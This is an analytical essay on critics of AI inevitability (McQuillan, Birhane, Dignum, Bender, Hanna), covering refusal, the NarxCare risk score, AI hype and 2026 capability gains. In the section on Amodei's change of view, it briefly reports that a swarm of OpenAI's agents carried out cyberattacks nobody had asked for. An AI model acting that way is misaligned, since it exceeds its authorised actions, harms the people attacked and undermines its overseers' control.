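# Critical AI scholars who reject AI inevitability: McQuillan, Birhane, Dignum, Bender and Hanna

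## What it means to call AI inevitable, and who disputes it

To call artificial intelligence (AI) inevitable is to claim that advanced AI will arrive and spread whatever people decide. Heads of AI companies make this claim, and so do some of the people who most fear the technology. The scholars Dan McQuillan, Abeba Birhane, Virginia Dignum, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have disputed it for much of the 2020s. All five hold that identifiable people choose to build AI in its present form and that others may choose differently, but they differ on how to respond and on what current systems can do. McQuillan wants people to refuse AI, while Dignum wants governments and international bodies to steer it.

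Most of the argument now concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems.

People who call AI inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually build its most advanced forms, that no company or country can stop developing it while its rivals carry on, or that everyone must use it or fall behind. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

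### Building, racing and adopting

The clearest form of the building version is the "technological completion conjecture", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" means consistent with physical law and material limits. On this view, the short-term path of research does not matter much, because even if funders neglect a line of work for decades, instruments and general understanding keep improving until even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could fail. A capability might be physically possible but stay too difficult forever, or people might never develop the one technology that would deliver it, even though research continued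 elsewhere. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on some kind of AI is relying on the second possibility.

The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it gives no date and leaves open who will build a technology and in what form. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. He also said that a reader can accept the general picture while denying any strong inevitability, since the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere or not at all if history were re-run. The conjecture therefore gives almost no guidance to a government deciding this year whether to permit a data centre.

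Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, made a much stronger claim in a 2025 essay called "The future of AI is already written". It argued that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now chooses. As evidence, it cited the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years of separate development. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago offered the wheel as a counterexample. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but moved their goods without carts, and the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull anything.

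That is strong evidence against a fixed order of invention, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, since carts did reach Mexico in the end. Drago replies that if an arrival at any date and by any route would satisfy the claim, no observation could ever refute it. So the conjecture is a guess about the very long run, and people misuse it when they treat it as a forecast.

People can delay technologies considerably, judging by the evidence that the AI researcher Katja Grace collected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that she guessed to be valuable and that people had slowed or left alone out of concern for safety or ethics, among them human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can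 also stall without any such concern. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 what mould did to bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Most of these cases are delays, so they also don't refute Bostrom's conjecture. But Grace also described a habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time at all, and a delay of thirty years matters to people alive now.

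The race version requires no theory of the long run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states it in full in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed extracts, including a line about a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei argues that if one company abstains, others will build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stops, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states will keep going, and nobody can persuade them to stop because AI is so valuable and a ban cannot be enforced. He concludes that halting the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". In the same passage he also makes a building claim, that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, but the race argument does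 not depend on it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. A party that stops alone therefore ends up worse off. An enforceable agreement changes these incentives, and by July 2026 some employees at the labs were asking for one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required coordination to slow the race.

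Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is also an open question. Grace observed that people everywhere eat almost no sand, without any treaty, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If the builders of an AI system came to believe that it would ruin its owner too, most of the pressure to build it first would disappear.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Under the plan, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators at once, companies in democracies would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The change was only partial, since Amodei still ruled out a halt to training and in January had already allowed for a "slight moderation" of the pace, made possible by denying chips to autocracies. Amodei's position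 changed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Anthropic still had the same rivals, but Amodei now thought the danger was greater and that coordination, which had looked hopeless, was worth attempting. So at least part of what January's essay presented as a fixed constraint was a political forecast, which can shift when influential people change their minds.

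The World Bank provided an example of the adoption version on 4 August 2026, when it urged developing countries to use AI tools to improve government and warned that they risked falling behind, as reported in the Jamaica Observer's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind* (2026). Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a lifeline that these countries should seize. Strictly speaking, this is a claim that countries that refuse AI will be much worse off, not that adoption is inevitable, since urging countries to adopt AI implies that they could refuse. How much worse off they would be depends on whether the tools work and how many others adopt them, and neither follows from the fact that the tools exist.

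Hanna regards this sort of warning as the core of AI hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence and serve those who sell it. In the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she called it a fear of missing out and described how it affects managers afraid of competitors, teachers afraid of failing their students, and workers afraid of being slower than their colleagues. When asked in the same episode about students who get left behind, Bender asked where everyone else was supposed to be going. That is a fair question about the metaphor, but it is less help to a worker whose employer ranks staff by output. That worker is under real pressure from the employer to adopt AI, and may lose the job even if everyone else is heading somewhere bad.

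### Technological determinism and the older reply

The stronger forms of the inevitability claim rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, objected that this view "glosses over the human decisions and power structures involved" and so makes a choice look inevitable. Mechanize's essay is determinist in this sense. Bostrom's paper is not, or not fully, since he wrote that one can give technology a large role in history without embracing any strong determinism. Amodei's race argument hardly needs determinism because it relies on rivalry between people.

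Scholars of technology challenged determinism long before ChatGPT. Social constructivists hold that social interests shape which machines get built. Davis (2021) applied this idea to AI in *Culture Machine*, arguing that only human activity makes technologies and that economic, political, personal and cultural agendas always drive their development. In a 2010 essay that Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*, the historian Leo Marx wrote, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." He thought that people had come to treat technology as an agent in its own right, and that this relieved citizens of having to make decisions.

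The recent history of AI offers constructivists plenty of support. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when, as Drago notes, keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Different decisions at any of these points would probably have changed the timing of AI's development, and perhaps the kind of AI that came to dominate. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Dignum pointed out that researchers also know how to build AI from explicit rules, plans and causal relations. Such systems are easier to inspect and regulate, but they now receive little attention because systems trained on data dominate the field.

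This reply is limited because, if human agendas *always* drive technology, they drove both the plough and the chatbot, so pointing to them does not show which of these technologies people could have stopped.

### What "a political choice" can mean

The slogan that AI is a political choice can mean three things. In a causal sense, it means that people's decisions bring AI about. In a feasibility sense, it means that things could realistically go otherwise. In a democratic sense, it means that the people AI affects ought to decide about it, which is a claim about rights rather than a prediction.

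People cause a motorway to exist at each step: ministers approve the route, engineers design it and contractors build it. But if the region's only port lies behind hills with a single gap, freight through the gap has doubled, and every party with a chance of governing supports the road, it is doubtful that the outcome could have been different. A driver who sells their car in protest would not change it. The family whose house stands in the gap may still have a right to a hearing and a vote, even if the vote would not change the route.

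Dignum told the Carnegie Council that AI "is not weather". People build it, she argued, and therefore they have options, "starting with the option of not building it". This moves rather quickly from who causes AI to what they can feasibly do about it, and the motorway example shows that the step needs support. In support, she argued that a very small group makes most of the decisions, and that public bodies and pension funds could spend the money they put into AI on something else. A small group with known funders is at least easier to constrain than a scattered crowd. She also concluded only that AI is "much less inevitable" than its promoters suggest, which is easier to defend than the claim that anyone could simply stop it.

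The distinction also shows that Amodei would deny little of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. September's essay had already granted that society must have a say in how people use the technology. A critic who shows only that people make AI has therefore not contradicted him. The remaining dispute is about whether enough people could stop or redirect the building, and whether the public's say extends to whether companies build such systems as well as to how people use them.

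Drago's word "technocalvinism" refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Drago complains that belief in a fixed technological future leaves the people who build it blameless. An engineer whom a rival would replace still did the work, and that matters for blame even where it is doubtful that the technology could be stopped. Drago also charges that believers in inevitability contradict themselves when they recruit, but this is less convincing. Mechanize said openly that it wanted to hasten the outcome, and a person can consistently try to speed up what they think is coming anyway.

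### The five scholars

Dan McQuillan trained as a physicist and has taught computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. His main text is *Resisting AI* (2022). He goes furthest of the five by arguing for refusal, which means declining to build, buy or use AI systems, alone or with others, as a political act.

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They treat the inevitability claim as part of a sales pitch, and they find it among both "boosters", who promise that powerful AI will save humanity, and "doomers", who warn that it may destroy humanity. The two camps present themselves as opposites, but Bender said on KQED that both take AI to be imminent and inevitable and differ only about the outcome. This is true of some people who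 fear AI, but not of Grace, who takes the danger of extinction seriously and for that reason insists that people can decline to build AI.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argued that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. If she is right, "AI is inevitable" has no definite subject, and anyone who asserts it should say which system they mean, and for what use, before debating whether it is feasible. Dignum also complains that the term now covers everything, but she still uses it to name a field much wider than language models.

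Virginia Dignum is professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden and has worked on AI since the 1980s. In *The AI Paradox* and elsewhere she defends responsible AI, which means guiding the technology through design choices, law and oversight. This includes asking whether to use AI at all, so she and McQuillan can oppose the same system. But she wants international institutions to govern AI, while he looks to people to refuse it themselves.

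Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Her best-known work includes *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), written with colleagues, and audits of the data companies use to train their models. Such audits can give regulators grounds to restrict a system and campaigners grounds to reject it outright.

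## McQuillan's case for resistance, from 2022 to 2026

McQuillan published *Resisting AI* a few months before ChatGPT came out. The book mostly criticizes classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases how to sort people into groups. He starts with what a classifier does mathematically, then asks why a government short of money would want one, and ends with the kind of politics he thinks this use of classifiers suits.

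The mathematics is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a town council pays hardship grants and trains a program on its old files, which record whom staff caught overclaiming. The program finds three things associated with overclaiming and gives each a weight: 10 points for each missed appointment, 15 for each change of address in the past two years, and 5 for each month of unpaid rent. The council then freezes the grant of anyone who scores above 50. Amira has missed two appointments, moved once and owes two months' rent, so she scores 45 and keeps her grant. Ben's record is the same except that he moved twice, because his landlord sold the flat, so he scores 60 and loses his grant. The decision boundary consists of all the combinations that add up to exactly 50. Real systems often use many more inputs, and deep learning can draw very complicated boundaries, but the boundary still divides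 people into two groups.

Suppose the council's budget shrinks and it lowers the cut-off to 40. Amira loses her grant too, though nothing in her life has changed. McQuillan (2022) describes roughly this in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an article adapted from the book, when he calls AI's methods of deciding who gets what "forms of rationing". After the financial crash of 2008, public bodies faced more demand with less money. Scores let them separate "deserving" claimants from the rest and present a cut as a technical upgrade. Nobody wrote a rule that people who move house twice get less help, so no councillor had to defend one.

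This also leaves Ben with little to argue against. He could dispute a rule, or show that it didn't apply to him, but he faces only a correlation in other people's files, and he may not even know about it. McQuillan calls this an "algorithmic state of exception". The Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt developed the original term in the 1920s to describe a sovereign's suspension of the law in an emergency. McQuillan thinks scores can have the same effect piecemeal, on whoever lands on the wrong side of a boundary. His model is the no-fly list, which keeps people off planes for reasons they can neither see nor challenge.

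Finally, once a score marks certain people as suspect, politicians can present them as a threat and stop talking about rents or wages. McQuillan fears that in a severe enough crisis, a government would use such scores to decide whom to keep alive. He calls this "necropolitics", a word he borrows from the philosopher Achille Mbembe for a form of power that lets some people die by withholding things like housing and medicine.

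In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan denies that AI is inherently fascist and says only that it "lends itself to 'fascization'", as Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) pointed out in a review of the book. He is less careful in a later essay, *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, where he describes the far right's technologies as "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist". The earlier wording is easier to defend. The later wording is also hard to reconcile with his opposition to inevitability, because if a technology's politics are innate, people can't do much about them except reject the technology.

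### What happened to NarxCare

NarxCare is a real system that works much like the invented council's. American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, uses a patient's entries to calculate an Overdose Risk Score between 000 and 999, which doctors and pharmacists can see. McQuillan reported that hospitals and doctors had refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. One known failing was that a dog's medicine counted against its owner, because vets often prescribe opioids for dogs in the owner's name. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult such databases or risk professional sanction.

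Part of this description looks wrong. McQuillan wrote that NarxCare trawls "medical and other records", and that past sexual abuse had served as a predictor in such systems. Bamboo Health denies in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that NarxCare has ever contained medical claims, health records or sexual assault history. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical documentation it released in September 2023 is consistent with the denial. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documentation lists inputs such as the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and the daily dose. The problem with the dogs could still occur, since their prescriptions would appear in the same dispensing records.

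The evidence on validation is much worse for the company. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that nobody had yet tested how the score affected patients' health. Three studies of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan had tested only its predictions, and found it somewhat predictive and comparable with simpler checklists of "red flags". Bamboo Health's marketing said the score was only for raising awareness, but its user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of scores.

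In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take the software off the market. Anson reported in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the FDA rejected the petition on 21 July as outside the scope of its petition process, so the rejection doesn't show whether the complaint was right. Lynn Webster, a senior fellow at the centre, later warned that overestimating a patient's risk can lead doctors to force the patient off their medicine or abandon them, which could make an overdose more likely (Pain News Network, *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*).

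Wang and colleagues then tried to rebuild the score from the published documentation, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, which means that 75 of every 100 patients the model flags had the outcome it predicts. For the rebuilt models, the figure was between 1 and 32 of every 100, even after the team added data on patients' neighbourhoods and tried more powerful methods. The comparison is imperfect because Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths in a Midwestern state, whereas the rebuilt models predicted either the start of treatment for opioid addiction or a recorded opioid-related diagnosis. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the score is wrong, but they couldn't come close to its reported performance or find out why, and other outsiders who want to check it face the same problem.

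NarxCare is still widely used. Bamboo Health says its users include more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains, though it also says that nobody should refuse medicine based on the score alone. Patients can't open NarxCare themselves. They can ask their state for the prescription data behind it and have mistakes corrected, but that doesn't help someone whose score is misleading even though their record is accurate. That person can talk to the doctor who refused them or complain to the state's medical board. They are in the same position as Ben, and McQuillan's argument has held up well in this case.

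### The score or the cuts

The 2023 documentation also showed that the Overdose Risk Score comes from a basic logistic regression, which has ten inputs by Bamboo Health's count. It is essentially the council's weighted sum, plus a formula that turns the total into a probability. Statisticians had used logistic regression for decades before anyone talked about deep learning.

That supports the critics who find the book's technical analysis too thin for its claims. Reviewing it for the LSE Review of Books, Stürmer and Carrigan praised its explanations of machine learning but thought they were poorly connected to the political argument. In their view, McQuillan rarely goes beyond twentieth-century antifascist critiques of bureaucracy, and the link between fascism and AI in particular is tenuous. Very little in the NarxCare case depends on anything new about AI. Bamboo Health's secrecy did more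 to make the score opaque than the model's complexity did.

McQuillan's material on Covid-19 raises the same problem. He reports that under British guidelines in the first wave, doctors were to treat patients with learning disabilities as "frail", which put them behind others for ventilators. Officials were treating people as disposable, which is horrifying, but they did it with a written guideline and no classifier. In the same article he says that none of the hundreds of AI tools built to predict Covid made any real difference. He also cites an estimate linking 120,000 excess deaths to the first few years of austerity, but budget cuts can kill people without software.

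Austerity may explain much of the harm in the invented council. The budget determines how many people lose their grants, and the model determines which people. Without the model, the council would have no more money and would still turn people away, perhaps through a queue or a caseworker's hunch, and caseworkers have prejudices too. Amira and Ben would gain more from a bigger budget than from the end of scoring. But a score makes the cut easier to impose and harder to fight, because there is no written rule for voters to object to. I think AI is responsible for that harm, though it is smaller than the book's language suggests.

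Institutions can also use a score to give people more attention. The US Veterans Health Administration's model, STORM, estimates patients' risk of overdose or suicide, and staff review the cases of those with the highest scores. The system suggests ways to reduce each patient's risk, and McElfresh and colleagues describe randomised evaluations of its effect on health. STORM predicts less well for older, non-white and female veterans. Still, someone who wants to resist every risk score has to explain why STORM should be abandoned too.

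McQuillan could reply that by "AI" he never meant only the arithmetic. *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, in Scottish Left Review, defines AI as an "apparatus", a mix of ideas, investments, policies and institutions that together produce a certain kind of result. By that definition, NarxCare and STORM are different even if their formulas are similar. That seems fair, but it means the complaint about NarxCare applies to one apparatus and isn't enough to make a case against AI in general.

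### Councils instead of governance

McQuillan thinks a regulator who asks whether NarxCare is accurate, or equally accurate for everyone, is asking too late, because asking this assumes that pharmacists will score their patients. He dismisses the "timid idea of AI governance" for accepting in advance what people are already being subjected to, and expects no help from "liberal mechanisms of regulation and reform". His view had not softened by July 2025, when the abstract of his talk *Decomputing as Resistance* (McQuillan, 2025) called such restraints "tokenistic".

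The FDA's handling of NarxCare gives McQuillan some support. Wang and colleagues note that FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device needing oversight, yet NarxCare has been sold without prior review. But the petition asked a regulator to remove the product, which is what a refuser would want. Governance can therefore start without accepting a product, as Dignum's version does.

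Cabello Fernández-Delgado admires the book but also thinks McQuillan dismisses the law too quickly. In 2023 Meta held back its social network Threads from the European Union, a decision Cabello Fernández-Delgado attributes largely to fear of lawsuits by the privacy group noyb under EU data protection law. Meta launched Threads there that December, so the law had modest success, delaying the launch by about five months.

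McQuillan's alternative starts with mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs directly and no agency decides who qualifies. He also wants workers' councils and people's councils to examine technologies and decide whether to accept them. Union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups could form these councils. He thinks the councils' form matters as well as their decisions, because people who deliberate together pay attention to the context and relationships that a score leaves out.

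*Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* takes its tests for technology from Ivan Illich, a social critic who wanted "convivial" tools that leave people free to shape their own lives. Illich proposed a kind of research with two tasks: to spot early when a tool is turning destructive, and to design tools that maximise everyone's liberty. Andrea Vetter later turned these ideas into questions anyone can ask about a technology, such as how it affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. A council looking at NarxCare might ask what it does to trust between a patient and a pharmacist, which an accuracy figure can't measure. McQuillan brought Illich's tests to his workplace in a 2025 seminar at Goldsmiths, published on his website. He argued there that the university's role is to resist the supposed inevitability of AI.

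It is much less clear how a council would enforce its decision. Stürmer and Carrigan found the book's alternatives "nebulous". Nathan Schneider, in a review of *Resisting AI*, called the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager" and saw no notable ones forming in response to ChatGPT. The closest to a major victory he could find was the Writers Guild of America strike, which was organised by an old-fashioned union. A union can stop production until the employer signs, but if a parent-teacher association votes against a chatbot, the school may buy it anyway. The workers in McQuillan's favourite example had some of a union's leverage, as they occupied the GKN factory and switched from making lorry axles to cargo bikes and solar panels.

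### From classifiers to language models

ChatGPT brought McQuillan a much larger audience but made his case harder to argue. McQuillan (2023) called it a "bullshit generator", a machine for guessing words. In an interview that July (McQuillan and Megson-Smith, 2023), he predicted that generative AI would deepen existing inequalities, with disastrous results for already marginalized people.

The argument about decision boundaries doesn't automatically apply to chatbots. Asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter doesn't sort anyone or cause anyone to lose a grant. Schneider suspected that many readers wouldn't recognise their own experience with chatbots in McQuillan's account of necropolitics.

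It carries over better when an institution tells a language model to do the sorting. McQuillan's example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, which set out to review all 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff gave an ordinary language model written instructions to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, or not. Diversity programmes were munchable, but direct patient care was not. This is again a classifier, but its boundary is set by plain English instructions instead of learned weights. The criterion is therefore easier to read than NarxCare's, though it is no easier to see how the model applied it to any particular contract. DOGE was sorting contracts, but a benefits office could sort claimants in the same way.

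McQuillan also continues to insist that the technology doesn't work. The abstract of a March 2026 talk, McQuillan (2026), *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, describes AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". *Labour's AI Action Plan*, an attack on the British government's plans that also argues for decomputing, dismisses the promised AI agents as already "dated and discredited". That judgement now looks wrong, since agents do much of the programming at the companies that build them. But most of McQuillan's case doesn't depend on AI failing to work. A government that wants to ration services would get more use out of a system that works, and a person denied services might find an accurate score just as hard to contest as an inaccurate one.

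### Decomputing

Since 2025 McQuillan's general argument against AI has rested more on scale. Large models need enormous amounts of data, computing power and energy, and he thinks they suit large, centralised institutions. DOGE illustrates his concern. Because the American state had gathered its payment and personnel systems into central databases, a handful of outsiders with the right passwords could take control of them almost overnight. A country that builds its own "sovereign" AI would still have this weakness. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, an April preprint, McQuillan (2026) argues that the push for digital sovereignty helps "emerging technofascism".

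McQuillan's answer is decomputing, which means refusing computing on that scale and replacing it with smaller tools under collective control. It borrows from degrowth, the movement to organise economies around social and ecological needs instead of expansion. The April preprint adds the term "deautomatisation" and uses the phrase "infrastructuring the common good", which also appears in the title of a September preprint, *Beyond AI: Infrastructuring the Common Good*. On this view, a dispute about a data centre's water supply should widen into one about who controls water and energy altogether.

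Refusal also looks most practical at data centres, because people can use a language model from anywhere, but the building that runs it needs land, power and usually permission. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan urged people to fight these buildings through their own assemblies and called appeals to the existing authorities fruitless.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 American voters decided directly on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cited CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026), which reported that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

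This is better evidence that people can refuse AI than any Schneider had. Very rich companies wanted to build, and residents of nearly 40 places voted against them. The votes also fit McQuillan's prediction that communities would compete with data centres for electricity and water. But voters acted through ordinary local elections, the sort of existing institution he had told people not to rely on. And a person can vote against a data centre because of the electricity bill and still happily use ChatGPT every day, so the results are weak evidence of how many people want to refuse AI itself.

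They also leave most of the industry untouched. A developer who loses in one town can try the next county, another state or another country, and existing data centres keep running. If enough places refuse, good sites will become scarce and building will get slower and more expensive, which could matter a lot. Forty-odd local measures are far too few to have that effect, and they don't address the race argument.

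A ban on new data centres also would not help the patients McQuillan wrote about in 2022. Their pharmacists could keep using a distant cloud service, and NarxCare does not need even that much computing, because a logistic regression with ten inputs would run on an old laptop.

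## Bender and Hanna's case against AI hype, from 2021 to 2026

McQuillan's argument doesn't fit language models well, but Bender was writing about them before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 she published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and a parrot talks without understanding what it says. Companies were training ever larger models on text that nobody had read through, and the four researchers objected to the energy this used and to the prejudices the models would pick up. In her 2026 article on the term "AI", Bender repeats another of their worries, that so much data makes a model seem objective, as if its output reflected no particular viewpoint.

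The philosophical claim behind the parrot metaphor dates from 2020, when Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle" teach a system meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, without ever having seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in the second person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the first person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

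Today's chatbots give decent advice about bears because people have written a lot of it down. Bender can reply that the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the advice. If meaning is by definition a link between words and things outside the text, nothing the systems do could refute that reply. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans made this point early in 2026 in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that no improvement in the models could ever count against a claim that holds "in principle". He added that predicting text across so many cases probably forces a model to build representations of the world. Training has also moved beyond prediction, since developers now reward models for answers that people prefer and for working through problems step by step. Accepting Bender's definition of meaning therefore doesn't settle which jobs a model can do.

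Bender is more convincing when she explains why people see minds in these systems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that people make sense of words by imagining what the writer meant, and do so by reflex even when there is no writer.

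### The sales pitch

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, argue that the label "AI" spreads this illusion to products that have little to do with chatbots. Someone impressed by a chatbot may more readily trust a program that helps to set bail if both are called AI. Bender and Hanna prefer the term "automation", which they sort into five kinds: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. The label's history partly supports them. Before the 2010s, companies that sold speech recognition and machine translation did not call them AI, because the term was out of fashion. They adopted it when deep learning became practical and funding arrived. By the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all venture capital was going to AI and machine learning companies.

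Companies sell AI partly by presenting it as inevitable. Bender and Hanna write that these companies and their investors have a deep financial interest in people seeing the technology as a "foregone conclusion". A shopkeeper who believes that every competitor will have a chatbot by next year has a reason to buy one now, and each such purchase makes the belief a little truer. Claiming that adoption is inevitable can therefore help bring it about, which is a good reason to challenge the claim early. Bender also calls it colonialist to assume that every nation must race towards the same AI future or end up on the wrong side of a "digital divide". The World Bank came close to making this assumption in its August 2026 warning to developing countries.

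But a seller's interest in a claim is only a reason to check it, since the makers of a good vaccine also want everyone to think they need it.

### Transcripts and criminal faces

For doing the checking, the book's last chapter suggests asking what is being automated, how the system is evaluated, who benefits, who is harmed, and what recourse they have. Mulvihill quotes these questions in *CBR*, a review of that chapter. If a company will not supply the information needed to answer them, Bender and Hanna take that as a good sign of pure hype.

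Two of the technologies that Bender lists as being called AI get very different answers. One is automatic transcription, which a clinic might use to write up what doctors say. The task has a right answer, because a person can listen to the recording and write down the words. An evaluator counts the words that the program got wrong, left out or added, and divides by the number of words spoken, so six mistakes in a 200-word note give an error rate of 3%. If one of the six is the missing "not" in "do not give penicillin", the rate counts it the same as the five that don't matter. The clinic therefore needs to know which words the program gets wrong, and whether it does worse with some accents. Doctors save time, but patients bear the consequences of mistakes and typists may lose work. Patients have some recourse if the clinic keeps the recording.

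People can refuse a transcription system even if it works well. In April 2026, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that accompanies Bender and Hanna's podcast, published "Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you".

The other example is software that supposedly identifies criminals from photographs. It fails at the first question because there is no real task to automate. Whether someone is a criminal depends on what they did and how the police and courts responded, and a face shows neither. Such a program can still score well. If its developer trains it on police photographs of convicts and staff portraits from company websites, it may sort 95% of them correctly by detecting that the staff are smiling. A more powerful model would detect smiles better but still couldn't tell who is a criminal. Bender objects that a better-than-chance result on such a dataset makes a senseless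 task look legitimate.

Matching a face to a photograph of the same person is a different task, and it has a right answer. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters after a search of 49 million photographs wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. If a program wrongly accepted only one photograph in a million, a search of that size would turn up about 49 innocent people. The detectives admitted the mistake when Williams held the printed picture next to his face. Better matching would prevent some wrongful arrests like his, so progress in AI is relevant to the objection in this case.

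Mulvihill reports that Bender and Hanna want governments to enforce existing law without exempting AI, ban some uses outright, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. Their position on the law is closer to Dignum's than to McQuillan's. They also want people to refuse AI, in ways that range from mocking a friend's AI-generated pictures to bargaining at work. Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that unions at the publisher Ziff Davis and the news service Law360 had won contract terms on generative AI, as the screenwriters did after a 148-day strike.

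### Jobs, and the Danish study

Bender and Hanna predict that AI won't replace your job but "will make your job a lot shittier". In the same interview, Hanna supported this with an incident at Microsoft, where the company's coding assistant, Copilot, proposed a fix that checked for an error without dealing with its cause, and an engineer then had to coax it into writing tests. She added that a Danish survey of 25,000 workers had found no real increase in productivity, or gains that were outweighed by the new tasks the tools created.

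The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran that study. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations at about 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users did report saving about 3% of their working time, so Hanna's summary goes a little too far. The study is better evidence against the warning that everyone must use AI or fall behind, because Danes who had not taken up chatbots by 2024 had lost no noticeable pay as a result.

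That was before agents could work for hours on their own, so it is weak evidence about 2026. In September, the journalist Brian Merchant still thought the prediction was holding up. He introduced a conversation with Hanna in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) by writing that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. But by November, in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender herself was talking about people "being displaced because their boss says a machine can do their job", which leaves open whether the boss is right.

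### The record of 2026

The boss's claim now often has some merit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its November 2026 paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, mostly on software tasks.

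OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November. The conjecture held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-sided solid, in any number of dimensions. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that the disproof passed Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. This matters for Bender's argument because the illusion that ELIZA produced, of a mind behind fluent prose, cannot explain the result. Lean rejects a false proof however fluently it is written.

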